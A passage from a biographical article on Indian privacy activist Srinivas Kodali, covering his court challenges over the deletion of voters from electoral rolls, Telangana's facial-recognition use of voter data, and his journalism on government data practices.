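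The Commission replied that its software only flagged entries with similar personal details, and that local officers checked them and decided what to delete. It had stopped collecting Aadhaar numbers in August 2015, after a Supreme Court order. In April 2022 Chief Justice Satish Chandra Sharma (2022) refused all of Kodali's requests in *Srinivas Kodali vs The Election Commission Of India*. The court found no documentary proof of mass deletions, remarked that the case was four years old, and said anyone wrongly removed could apply to be put back.

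Kodali could not easily meet the demand for proof, because the log he had asked for was the best evidence of who had been deleted and when. The Commission's answer also left open whether officers, even if they made every decision, had done little more than approve the software's suggestions, and only the records could show that.

Kodali appealed, despite his doubts about court orders. On 14 December 2022 the Supreme Court asked the Commission and the government to respond and called the matter "an important issue", according to Deccan Herald. The order, *Srinivas Kodali versus The Election Commission of India & Ors* (2022), set a date six weeks later but decided nothing, and no judgment appears to have followed. According to The Reporters' Collective, the Commission has since told the Supreme Court that it stopped using its software for finding duplicates after 2023 because the software was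 so poor. This strengthens the case for an audit, although it does not show that officers wrongly deleted anyone in 2015.

Another part of the appeal is better supported. Bar and Bench's *Important issue* reported Kodali's claim that the Commission had let state governments access and copy voter card data. On 28 August 2025 he complained to Telangana's chief electoral officer that the state was using voters' names and photographs for facial recognition. He asked for an audit, and for every agency outside the electoral office to delete the photographs.

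The system at issue checked that pensioners were still alive by comparing a selfie they uploaded with the photograph on their voter card. S. Q. Masood, another privacy activist, had used the Right to Information Act to obtain an invoice from Posidex, a Hyderabad company that worked on the software. The invoice listed an "integration" to compare the two pictures. One of the company's two heads told The Reporters' Collective that, as far as he knew, the app did not use the Commission's data, which seems inconsistent with the invoice. The other said Posidex had no access to the data, which could be true because the state hosted the app in its own data centre.

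The chief electoral officer, C. Sudarshan Reddy, confirmed the main allegation in a letter dated 23 September. According to The Reporters' Collective, the state had used the names, voter card numbers and photographs of 216,488 voters between March 2019 and July 2021 without telling his office. The state government did not answer his question about whether private companies had seen the data.

Reddy's letter and Kodali's complaint differ on how the state got the data. Kodali traced it to the 2015 attempt to link voter cards to Aadhaar, when the electoral office gave its database to a state data hub. Reddy agreed that this happened, but wrote that the pension system used a separate connection, which his office had approved for printing voter cards. The letter covers only pensions, while Kodali said the transport and education departments used the same tool. A 2023 state presentation partly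 supports him. It described checks of students' identities against voter card data, and a 2020 trial of facial recognition at ten polling booths.

### Journalism and present role

Kodali has written for at least seven Indian news and opinion outlets, usually about the data practices of a particular government body. The Leaflet, a legal affairs site, published his article on voter deletions in Telangana on 17 March 2019. The News Minute, which covers southern India, has published him most regularly. He wrote there in April 2021 about why he did not want to link his tax number to Aadhaar, and in July 2023 about how much data Andhra Pradesh's village and ward volunteers collect. The News Minute also ran three of his articles on TS-COP in June 2024, and the news site Newslaundry reprinted the first.

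Kodali writes about police powers as well as software. In *Where the Police Act as Judge, Jury & Executioner*, published in the New Indian Express, Kodali (2024) complained that Telangana's police had never published a manual of their rules and had refused to release one under the Right to Information Act. He has also written for The South First about the use of preventive detention against opposition parties. Scroll's *Stories written by Srinivas Kodali* lists a rare piece on another country, a history of how American campaigners defeated a government plan to weaken encryption in the 1990s. The Wire published his 2016 article on the draft data licence.

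The Leaflet described Kodali as an "independent researcher working on data" in 2019, The News Minute called him a "hacktivist and researcher" in 2024, and The Reporters' Collective called him a privacy activist in 2025. Deccan Herald says he graduated from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. None of these descriptions mentions an employer, fellowship or grant, so it is unclear how he pays for his work. He appears to have remained independent in 2025, when he filed the voter data complaint in his own name.
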